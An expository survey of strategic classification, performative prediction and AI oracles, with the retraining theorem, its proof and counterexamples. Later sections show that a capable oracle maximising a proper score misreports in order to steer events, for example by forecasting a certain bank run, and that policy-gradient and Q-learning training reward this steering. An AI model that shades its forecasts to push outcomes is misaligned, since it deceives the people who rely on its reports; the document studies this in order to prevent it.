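# Which assumptions of strategic classification fail when a capable predictor can shape what it predicts

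## Strategic classification, performative prediction and AI oracles

Strategic classification and performative prediction are overlapping areas of machine-learning theory that study predictors whose outputs change the data later used to check the predictions. For example, applicants rearrange their finances to suit a lender's published scoring formula, and a quiet road fills up when a navigation service sends every driver down it. Standard machine-learning theory does not cover these effects because it assumes that the distribution of cases is the same in use as in training, whatever the model outputs.

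Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry that a prediction can change its own outcome to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority would prompt economic activity that invalidated it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that a public forecast can still come true as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

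Researchers in both areas have since proved that, under stated conditions, a classifier stays accurate even when people game it, or a model converges if its owner keeps retraining it. The typical applications are credit scores, school admissions and recommendation systems. It is much less clear how useful these guarantees are when the predictor is an AI system that is rewarded for accuracy and can work out how the world will react to its answers.

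### The lender and its applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game between two players, such as a lender and its pool of applicants. Each applicant has features, such as income and number of credit cards, and a true label, which is +1 if the applicant will repay and −1 if not. The lender first commits to a classifier and publishes it. Applicants can then change their features, at a cost, before the lender classifies them. The lender's payoff is the probability that its verdict on the altered features matches the true label of the original ones. An applicant's payoff is the verdict, +1 or −1, minus the cost of the change.

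Both players know the cost function. In the idealised version, the lender also knows the whole population and everyone's true label. In the more realistic version, it knows only the cost function and has to learn about repayment from labelled examples. The applicants see the published classifier exactly.

A best response is the change of features that gives an applicant the highest payoff against the published classifier. Acceptance raises a rejected applicant's verdict from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A rejected applicant therefore moves to the accepted set of features with the lowest cost to reach if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise doesn't move. An accepted applicant has no reason to move.

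Suppose a single score from 0 to 10 describes each loan applicant, and people whose real score is above 6 repay. Raising the score costs 1 per point, and each applicant can afford at most 2 points. A lender that publishes a cut-off of 6 will accept everyone whose real score is above 4, because they can all afford to reach it. If it publishes a cut-off of 8 instead, only applicants whose real score is above 6 can reach it. The lender then gets every case right, but reliable borrowers between 6 and 8 have to pay for points they would not otherwise need.

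A game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it is called a Stackelberg game. The lender's best commitment, given that applicants will best-respond, is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that provably comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable accuracy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. (In their example, a school counts the books in a family's home, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.) For general costs, they showed that even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a great many other hard problems can also be solved efficiently.

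The result depends heavily on what the lender knows, and so does most later work. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reports that papers in the field generally assume the institution knows everything about applicants' values and costs of change, and lacks only their original features. Most also assume that applicants see the whole classifier. Podimata attributes this convention to the Stackelberg framing and considers it unrealistic, since real applicants seldom know the full rule. In repeated versions of the game, an applicant responds to the current round's classifier.

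### The response map

Strategic classification assumes that the data change because people want something and will spend money or effort to get it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models the change without assuming a reason for it. θ denotes the parameters of a model, and D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that follows once an institution deploys that model. The function D is the response map (called the "distribution map" in the literature). It can represent applicants who game a classifier, as well as effects that the lender's game leaves out. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the true label changes and not just the features.

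The natural measure of a model is then its expected loss on the data that it brings about, the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case z. The parameters affect both the loss and the data, so a good model can be defined in two different ways.

- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, with those data held fixed. Retraining on them returns the same model.
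- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so that every rival has to face the data that the rival would produce.

A model is stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution responds weakly enough to the model.

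Their example of a biased coin shows how the stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's bias apart from any effect of the prediction, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. The loss is squared error. An institution that refits its model to the data produced by some θ will choose μ + εθ, because that matches the frequencies it observes. Refitting changes nothing when θ = μ + εθ, so the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model minimizes the expected loss, including the prediction's effect on the coin. This loss is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models agree only if ε is zero.

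Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so when X is +1 it predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3, so it predicts about 83%, but heads comes up about 77% of the time. Its prediction is off by more than six percentage points, yet its expected loss is lower (0.183 against 0.1875) because the prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

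Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name the two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is smaller. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by about 0.007, but the resulting shift in the data lowers the loss by about 0.011, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

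Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. An institution can collect data under its present model, refit, and see whether the model changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that no such test exists for optimality, which requires comparing the model with every other model, each on the data it would have produced. An institution can make this comparison if it knows the response map, but not if it has only seen data from one deployment.

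The lender's game is a special case of this framework in which the response map draws an applicant, lets the applicant best-respond to θ, and records the new features with the old label. Perdomo and colleagues state that the Stackelberg equilibrium is the same as the performative optimum, since both are the classifier with the lowest loss after applicants have responded. A lender who only retrains, instead of solving the game, will at best converge to a stable point, which may not be near this optimum.

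The basic response map is general, but it has no memory, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same data. It also omits how long adjustment takes, since D(θ) describes only the situation after everyone has finished adjusting. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may adjust to new route advice within hours, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn how a new scoring model works.

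### Oracles and scoring rules

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that answers questions or makes forecasts and takes no other action. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) credits the idea to a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Oracles are appealing because they affect the world only through their answers, and because designers can build them without giving them long-term goals. But people ask questions in order to act on the answers, so *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats the answers themselves as the remaining danger. A self-fulfilling forecast is one of the milder ways an answer can shape events.

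To train an oracle, a developer needs some reward for good answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider the obvious candidate. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the reported probability and on what then happened. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can do no better in expectation than to report q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known case is the squared-error or Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the report and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event has probability q whatever the forecaster reports, the expected score is

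−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report affects only the squared gap between p and q, so the best report is p = q. This argument assumes that q stays fixed as p varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules takes this for granted, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. If the report changes q, it also changes the term q(1 − q), and the score no longer guarantees that honest reporting is best.

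The oracle case is simpler than the lender's. A single reported probability p replaces the model parameters θ, and a function f(p), the probability of the event once the oracle has announced p, replaces the response map D(θ). For example, a yes/no question might have the response f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6), where α measures how strongly the event's probability responds to the report. With α = 0.5, announcing 0.8 produces a true probability of 0.7, and announcing 0.6 produces 0.6. A report is a fixed point if it is correct after being announced, so that f(p) = p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the fixed points are exactly the performatively stable reports. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on such reports when making decisions.

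Fixed points may not exist, and there may be more than one. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of epidemic cases in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the announced probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing then prevents the outbreak, while at any lower forecast there is no distancing and the outbreak happens, so no forecast is correct. This is possible because f jumps at one half. If f is continuous, an argument from Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon shows that a fixed point exists, since the graph of f runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge and must meet the diagonal. It may meet the diagonal several times. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. An honest forecaster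 could publish any of the three, but the chance of a bank run would be very different in each case.

The table sets the three settings side by side.

| | Strategic classification | Performative prediction | Oracle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the predictor side sets | a published classifier | model parameters θ | a reported probability p |
| What comes back | altered features | data from D(θ) | an event with probability f(p) |
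| Who knows the response | the institution, through the cost function | usually nobody | the oracle, if it is capable enough |
| Self-consistent solution | a classifier that retraining leaves unchanged | performatively stable model | fixed point, f(p) = p |
| Best-scoring solution | Stackelberg equilibrium | performatively optimal model | report with the highest expected score |

### Five assumptions

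Between them, the classical guarantees rest on five assumptions.

1. The predictor ignores its own influence: each refit takes the latest data as given and disregards how the new model will change them. This describes the predictor.
2. Predictions have little influence: a small change in the model shifts the distribution of the data by at most a small multiple ε, the sensitivity, of that change. This describes the world.
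3. The response is known and smooth: the institution knows how people will react, or at least their reaction has no sudden jumps. Knowledge of the response describes the predictor's side, and smoothness describes the world.
4. People do not look ahead: they respond to the model now in force and not to the effect that their behaviour will have on later models. This describes the world, or more exactly the people in it.
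5. Each round stands alone: the same model or report always meets the same response, and nothing carries over from one round to the next. This describes the interaction.

No single theorem uses all of these assumptions in full, so when one fails, only some of the guarantees are lost. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues requires the cost function, but it accounts for how applicants will respond and so doesn't need a predictor that ignores its own influence. The retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues applies even to an institution that knows nothing about anyone's costs, provided that the sensitivity is small and the institution simply refits to whatever data arrive.

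A better predictor does not break all five assumptions at once. If an AI system understands the response map, it is clearly less reasonable to assume that the predictor ignores its own influence. But whether people look ahead depends on the people.

### The capable oracle

A capable oracle, as used here, knows the response map f well and chooses the report with the best expected score, taking into account the report's own effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues model their forecaster this way, and the people who set its scoring rule do not know f. In the lender's game, by contrast, the institution that designs the classifier has this knowledge. The difference matters for oversight because an institution that does not know f cannot tell directly from one report and one outcome whether the oracle learned about the outcome or steered it.

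The capable oracle is an idealisation based on two assumptions, one about what the system knows and one about what it aims to do. A real system might satisfy either assumption without the other.

As for the predictor's aim, current training can be quite far from the ideal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, with proper scoring rules as the reward. The model saw only information from before a cut-off date. It produced eight forecasts per question, and training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the eight. The events had already happened and all eight forecasts were scored against the same recorded outcome, so no forecast could earn a higher reward by changing what happened. Training of this kind gives a system no direct encouragement to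 steer events, even though the reward is a proper score.

The same experiment gives some reason not to treat a trained model as an exact maximiser of its score. Turtel and colleagues compared models trained on five strictly proper scoring rules, all of which make the truth the best report. If training had reached that best report, the five models would have been interchangeable, but they differed in calibration. On 965 held-out questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was about 4 percentage points for the model trained on the logarithmic score and about 10 for the model trained on a rule that puts most of its weight near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the exact ranking may not hold up. The experiment also leaves the claim about knowledge open, because nobody asked the models how readers would react to a published forecast.

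*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to model how its predictions affect outcomes without aiming to influence them. It estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data, and its training never uses the consequences of its deployed answers as a reward. It may still accurately model what will happen if it announces 0.8, treating the announcement as one more event with effects to forecast. Where several announcements would each come true, separate code chooses among them by criteria that people can audit. The paper supports the proposal with a theoretical argument but does not report a working system. If the proposal succeeds, the oracle would model f accurately but still not be capable in the sense above.

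Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, shares the goal but gives a reason for concern. A predictor whose score depends on what actually happens could, at least in principle, improve that score by choosing among self-fulfilling answers, and training might shape how it uses any remaining freedom to choose.

The ideal case is also worth studying even if no present system matches it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, arguing that a safety measure that works in the hardest case gives assurance in easier ones. That seems right for safety measures, but it does not extend to forecasts of behaviour. A proof that a capable oracle would misreport by ten points is no evidence that a given language model does. To forecast how a given system will behave, one has to look at how its developers trained and selected it. Bengio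 and colleagues note that even choosing among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment would create some pressure to steer outcomes. A developer applies that pressure by reinforcing the live forecasts that turned out best, or by keeping whichever version had the lowest error in public use. The capable oracle is a more reasonable approximation of a system developed this way.

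## What the retraining theorem proves and where each premise is used

Many institutions retrain a model when its predictions become less accurate, so it matters whether repeated retraining converges. The retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which it does. An institution deploys a model, waits until the data have adjusted, fits a new model to the adjusted data, deploys that one, and repeats. Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ. A model θ is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ.

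The theorem has three premises, and each comes with a number.

- Sensitivity ε: if two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness β: the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data point or in the parameters.
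- Strong convexity γ: as a function of the parameters, the loss curves upward everywhere at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2.

Put ρ = εβ/γ. Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues states that, for any two models θ and φ,

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θ_PS, and retraining approaches it from any starting point θ₀. After t rounds,

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

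This is called linear convergence, which means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round.

An institution cannot meet the condition just by rescaling its parameters. Doubling their scale halves ε, but as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, it also halves the smoothness in the data and reduces the strong convexity to a quarter, so ρ does not change.

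### The linear example

The yes/no question with response f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6) is about the simplest case in which to watch the theorem work. The loss is squared error, (p − y)², with y equal to 1 or 0 as before. Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of change in p or y, so β = 2. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so γ = 2 as well. The earth mover's distance between two yes/no distributions is just the difference between their probabilities. Reports that differ by 0.1 produce probabilities that differ by 0.1α, so ε = α, and therefore ρ = α. (If α is negative, ε and ρ equal its absolute value.)

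After an institution announces p, the event happens with frequency f(p), and the report with the lowest squared error on those data is f(p). Retraining therefore replaces p with f(p). With α = 0.6 and a first report of 0.9, the next reports are 0.78, 0.708, 0.665 and 0.639. They converge to the fixed point of 0.6, with the gap shrinking by 40% each round. Getting within 0.001 of the fixed point takes 12 rounds, compared with 3 for α = 0.1 and 55 for α = 0.9. When α is negative, the forecast is partly self-defeating because raising it makes the event less frequent. With α = −0.6, the reports alternate around the fixed point (0.9, 0.42, 0.708, 0.535) but converge at the same rate as with α = 0.6.

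The gap here shrinks by exactly the factor ρ, the slowest rate the theorem allows. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the general rate for plain retraining is the best possible without further assumptions.

### The proof

The proof compares two refits. Suppose one institution has deployed θ and another has deployed φ, and let d be the distance between their refits G(θ) and G(φ). Consider the slope of the expected loss at G(φ) in the direction away from G(θ).

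1. On the data from θ, the loss is lowest at G(θ). Strong convexity makes the slope rise by at least γ for each unit of distance from there, so at G(φ) it is at least γd.
2. On the data from φ, the loss is lowest at G(φ) itself, so the slope there is zero. (At the edge of the permitted parameters it could be negative, which only helps the argument.)
3. Replacing φ's data with θ's data therefore raises the slope at this one point by at least γd. By sensitivity, the two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. By smoothness, the slope changes by at most β for each unit that the data move. The rise is thus at most βε‖θ − φ‖.

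Together these give γd ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality in the theorem. If ρ is below 1, G is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a closed set of parameters has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to that point from any starting point.

The proof uses strong convexity only in step 1, and sensitivity and smoothness only in step 3. Step 3 needs smoothness only in the data, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave out smoothness in the parameters when they restate the theorem.

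*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) generalises the inequality in step 3 to cases where the model affects only part of the data, multiplying ρ by the weight of that part. If that weight is one half in every round, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

The theorem assumes that the institution sees the whole distribution in each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that with a finite sample, retraining still gets within a chosen distance δ of the stable model and stays there, provided that ρ is below one half and the sample grows like (1/εδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten features and a label, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the required sample by about 2,000. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid most of this sampling requirement by taking one small gradient step after each observation and redeploying at once. With ρ below 1 and a bound on how noisy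 the gradients are, the expected squared distance from the stable model after k deployments falls in proportion to 1/k.

### Dropping a premise

Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the premises is dropped, there are problems on which retraining never converges.

The counterexample for strong convexity uses a loss with no curvature. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y always equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ. With ε = 0.1, β = 1 and a starting point of θ = 0.01, the outcome is 0.001, so the loss on the current data is 0.001θ. This line is lowest at θ = −1, so the refit jumps there. The outcome is then −0.1 and the loss is −0.1θ, so the next refit jumps to 1. That makes the outcome 0.1, which sends the refit back to −1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. A smaller ε makes the line flatter, but its lowest point is still at one end, so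 the jumps are just as large. A stable model exists at θ = 0, where the outcome is 0 and every model has the same loss, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

Adding a curved term (γ/2)θ² to this loss makes the refit −βy/γ, which equals −ρθ, so θ changes sign each round but shrinks towards 0 whenever ρ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues extend this remedy to smooth losses that are convex but not strongly convex. If ε is below 1 and the parameters are bounded, retraining with a suitable quadratic penalty converges to a model whose performative risk is within a margin of order √ε/(1 − ε) of the lowest possible.

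The example showing that smoothness matters uses the kinked loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is very large and y again equals εθ. The large C forces the refit to choose a θ that makes yθ at most −1, and the quadratic term selects the one closest to 1. From θ = 2, the outcome is 2ε, so the refit gives θ = −1/(2ε). The outcome is then −½, and the next refit returns θ to 2. With ε = 0.1, the model alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −5.

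The condition on ρ fails in an even simpler case. With squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, each refit replaces θ with 1 + εθ, and ρ = ε. At ε = 1, each refit adds 1 to θ, so no stable model exists.

Strong convexity is the premise that modern predictors most plainly lack. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel therefore look for conditions on the predictions instead of the parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues refine their result. Retraining converges if √ε·M/γ is below 1. Here M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ is the loss's strong convexity in the prediction, and ε, now defined with a different distance between distributions, measures how far the data shift as predictions change. Under a slightly stronger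 sensitivity condition, fitting to the average of the two latest data sets raises the limit to about 1.155.

This brings the theory closer to covering neural networks. The proof still assumes that each refit finds the best available model on the current data, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The difficulty doesn't arise in the linear example, because the report p is both the parameter and the prediction.

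### How far a stable model is from an optimal one

Convergence to a stable model is only useful if that model is reasonably good. Theorem 4.3 of Perdomo and colleagues bounds how far it can be from the best one. If the loss is γ-strongly convex, D is ε-sensitive, and the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data point, then every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal model.

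Let d be the distance between the two models. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on the stable model's data is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. Its loss must fall by at least this much when the data move to its own distribution, since otherwise it would not be optimal. But the data move by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and the bound follows. The optimal model offsets its poorer fit by steering the data, and low sensitivity limits how much steering can lower its loss. The argument uses neither smoothness nor the condition that ρ is below 1, but it does not prove that a stable model exists.

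In the linear example the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Switching between them changes the squared error by |2p − 1|, which is at most 1, so L = 1 and the bound is 2 × 1 × α/2 = α. The fixed point is 0.6, so for α = 0.1 the best-scoring report lies between 0.5 and 0.7. For α = 0.6 the theorem still holds and retraining still converges, but the bound doesn't rule out any probability from 0 to 1.

Proposition 4.2 adds that performative risk can be concave (curved downward) even when the loss is strongly convex and ρ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues use a version of the biased coin, whose performative risk contains the term (1 − 2ε)θ². For squared error ρ = ε, so any ε between ½ and 1 satisfies the retraining theorem but makes this term negative. The linear example behaves in the same way. If u stands for p − 0.6, the expected loss after the announcement is

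0.24 − 0.2αu + (1 − 2α)u²,

which is concave once α exceeds ½. At α = 0.6 the curve peaks at a report of 0.3. Someone who started at 0.2 and followed the slope downhill would finish at 0, with a loss of 0.24, and miss the lower loss of 0.16 at the other end. So the conditions that make the stable model easy to reach do not make the optimal one easy to find.

### Loan applicants who game the model

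In strategic classification the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium, so together these results give a guarantee for a lender who only retrains. Corollary 5.1 assumes smoothness, strong convexity and ρ below 1. It also assumes that the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data and at most K per unit change in the parameters. Under these assumptions, retraining converges at a linear rate to a stable classifier whose performative risk exceeds that of the Stackelberg equilibrium by at most 2Lε(K + Lε)/γ. Perdomo and colleagues describe these as the first sufficient conditions for retraining to overcome strategic behaviour.

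The premises exclude the most obvious loss, the number of wrong verdicts. In the earlier lender example, applicants repay if their real score is above 6, and each can add up to 2 points. Suppose real scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. With a cut-off of 7.5, everyone whose real score is between 5.5 and 7.5 moves up to 7.5. Three quarters of them repay, so a lender who refits to these data has no reason to reject the group. The cut-off is therefore stable, even though the lender accepts some people who will default and a cut-off of 8 would make no mistakes. Every cut-off from 7 to 8 is stable. The number of errors is flat in some places and jumps in others, so this loss is neither strongly convex nor smooth, and a stable classifier need not be unique or optimal.

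Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a credit-scoring simulation with a loss that does meet the premises. They used data on 18,357 people from a public Kaggle data set on loan defaults, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank fits a logistic regression to ten features, with a quadratic penalty to make the loss strongly convex. Applicants can alter three of the features: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant weighs a lower predicted risk against the effort of changing these features, which is the squared distance moved divided by 2ε. The best response is to move each alterable feature x to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weight on that feature. This does not change whether the applicant defaults. A larger ε makes gaming easier, and ε is also the sensitivity of the response map.

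Perdomo and colleagues tried ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Only ε = 0.01 satisfied the theorem's condition. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who reused the simulator, give β = 4.72 and γ = 0.054 on the original data, which puts the limit for ε, γ/β, at about 0.011. Yet they also found the stable model at ε = 100, where ρ = εβ/γ is nearly 9,000, by retraining until the model converged.

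So the condition was much stricter than necessary on this problem. This is consistent with the counterexamples, which show only that retraining can fail outside the condition. But it is no reason to expect the same margin on other problems. The people in the data set were real, but a formula generated their reactions and shifted everyone's features by the same amount. A uniform shift preserves the differences between applicants, which probably makes the bank's task easier than if some applicants could game the model with much less effort than others.

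### What each refit takes as given

The theorem also depends on each refit treating the current data as given, a premise left off its list because it is already part of the retraining procedure. Retraining therefore does only what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and any steering is a side effect.

The proof depends on this at step 2, where the slope of the loss on φ's data, with those data held fixed, is zero at G(φ). A predictor that accounted for its own influence would instead look for a point where a second slope is zero, which includes an extra term for the movement of the data. The concave examples show that strong convexity of the loss does not ensure that this second slope rises as step 1 requires.

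The premise can hold even when the institution knows the response map. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an institution able to simulate the response could run any number of retraining rounds before deploying a model. The first model it deployed would then be the stable one, provided that each simulated refit still took its data as given. In the linear example, such an institution takes the frequency f(p) as given at each refit, sets its prediction to match, and ends at 0.6. A capable oracle also knows f, but it chooses p to minimise the loss while accounting for the effect of p on f(p), and the retraining theorem does not determine what it will report.

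## The assumption that the predictor ignores its own influence

A capable oracle and an institution that only retrains can give different answers to the same question even when both minimise squared error, because only the oracle accounts for how its report affects the outcome.

### The best report in the linear example

The algebra is easiest if both probabilities are distances from one half. Let s = p − ½ for the report and w = f(p) − ½ for the event's true probability. The expected squared error is then

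¼ + s² − 2sw.

A retrainer holds w fixed, so each refit sets s = w and the reports approach the fixed point of 0.6. The oracle knows that w = 0.1(1 − α) + αs, and substituting this gives

¼ − 0.2(1 − α)s + (1 − 2α)s².

For α from 0 to 4/9, the lowest point is at s = 0.1(1 − α)/(1 − 2α). For α between 4/9 and 1, the best available report is 1. Retraining ends at 0.60, with an error of 0.240, in every row of this table.

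| α (equal to ρ) | Oracle's report | True probability after the report | Oracle's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.040 |

At α = 0.4 the oracle announces 80%, and the event then happens 68% of the time. Being wrong by 12 points adds 0.12² = 0.0144 to the oracle's error. But an event with a 68% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance, so the unavoidable part of the error, q(1 − q), falls from 0.24 to 0.2176. This reduction of 0.0224 is larger than the added 0.0144, so the total error falls by 0.008.

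At α = 0.6, the oracle reports a probability of 1.00 for an event that happens 84% of the time. Here ρ is 0.6, so the retraining theorem still applies. An institution that started from the oracle's report and retrained would move to 0.84, then 0.744, and eventually 0.60. Each refit would match the latest data better than the report it replaced, yet the expected error would rise from 0.16 to 0.24. The condition that ρ is below 1 limits how far a refit moves when the data move, but it does not limit how much a predictor like the oracle can reduce its expected error by moving the data.

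The oracle sometimes understates the probability instead of exaggerating it. If α is −0.6, so that a higher forecast makes the event less likely, its best report is about 0.573, but the event happens about 61.6% of the time. The low report moves the event's probability further above one half, which again makes the event easier to predict.

When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches, but it doesn't affect what a capable oracle reports. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run after a forecast of p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, where a run is unlikely, and retraining from any forecast above 0.6 leads to 0.9, where a run is likely. Under squared error, the oracle's best report is 1.00, after which a run happens 94.6% of the time and the expected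 error is 0.054. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected error of 0.09, and the best report at the low end has an expected error of about 0.078. The oracle would therefore forecast a certain bank run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been correct.

### Why a different proper score does not help

Replacing squared error with another strictly proper score does not avoid this problem for every response. Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that for any strictly proper score and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, some response f has p* as its only fixed point and yet makes another report score higher than p*. They show that f can also be a contraction, in which case retraining converges to p* even though another report would give the oracle a higher score.

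The reason is that strictly proper scores favour predictable events. Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when the event's probability is p. G is strictly convex for a strictly proper score, so on at least one side of the fixed point p* there is a report p′ with a higher G. Now let f be a straight line through the fixed point with a slope just below 1. Announcing p′ then makes the event's probability almost equal to p′, so the expected score is almost G(p′), which is higher than G(p*). With squared error and a fixed point of 0.6, reporting 1 beats reporting 0.6 for any slope above 0.4.

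The proof constructs f for a given score, so it does not show how often the problem arises. Theorem 2 addresses that question, and the intuition comes from small deviations from a fixed point. Let g(p), the oracle's stake in the event, be its score if the event happens minus its score if it does not, given a report of p. For squared error, g(p) = 2p − 1, so an oracle that has reported 0.6 scores 0.2 higher if the event happens than if it does not.

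A small departure from a correct report barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap (or in much the same way for other smooth scores). But it also changes the event's probability by f′(p) per unit, and each unit of probability changes the expected score by g(p). The slope of the expected score at a fixed point is therefore g(p)f′(p). An interior fixed point (strictly between 0 and 1) can be optimal only if this product is zero. Either g(p) is zero, so the score doesn't depend on whether the event happens, which for squared error is true only at ½, or f′(p) is zero, so the report has no influence at that point.

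Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a probability statement by drawing f at random from a family of smooth functions. They assume that the value and slope of f at any point have a bounded joint density, so no exact combination of the two has positive probability. If the score is also twice differentiable, then with probability one no interior report is both optimal and a fixed point. Gaussian processes, a standard model of random smooth curves, meet the density condition. The theorem also covers questions with more than two outcomes.

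The "almost never" result depends on that family. No forecast changes tomorrow's rainfall, so f is exactly flat and honest reporting is optimal. A realistic mix of questions would include many like this, but the density condition gives them probability zero. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the misreport, which is only about one percentage point when α = 0.1. It does show that an oracle with some influence, optimising fully, will not usually be honest.

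### Which training methods give credit for steering

The calculations so far assume an oracle that already maximises its expected score. Training methods that use the same score can differ in whether they push a system towards this behaviour, depending on how they assign credit.

Suppose a developer publishes a report, waits for the outcome, and then adjusts the report in the direction that would have scored better on that outcome. With squared error, the average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p. At α = 0.4, when a system reports 0.80, the event happens 68% of the time, so the adjustments lower the report even though 0.80 is the best-scoring one. They stop only at the fixed point, where f(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes this as a stop-gradient, because the calculation treats the outcome as a constant and so gives the predictor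 no credit for changing it.

Now suppose the developer has the system try many reports, lets each one produce an outcome, and reinforces the reports that scored well. This is a policy gradient, a basic method in reinforcement learning. Reports near 0.80 have the best average score over the outcomes they produce, so the system drifts towards 0.80. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible report and picks the report with the highest, has the same tendency. A search over training settings that keeps the system with the best accumulated score has it too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns more generally that the problem could arise if developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

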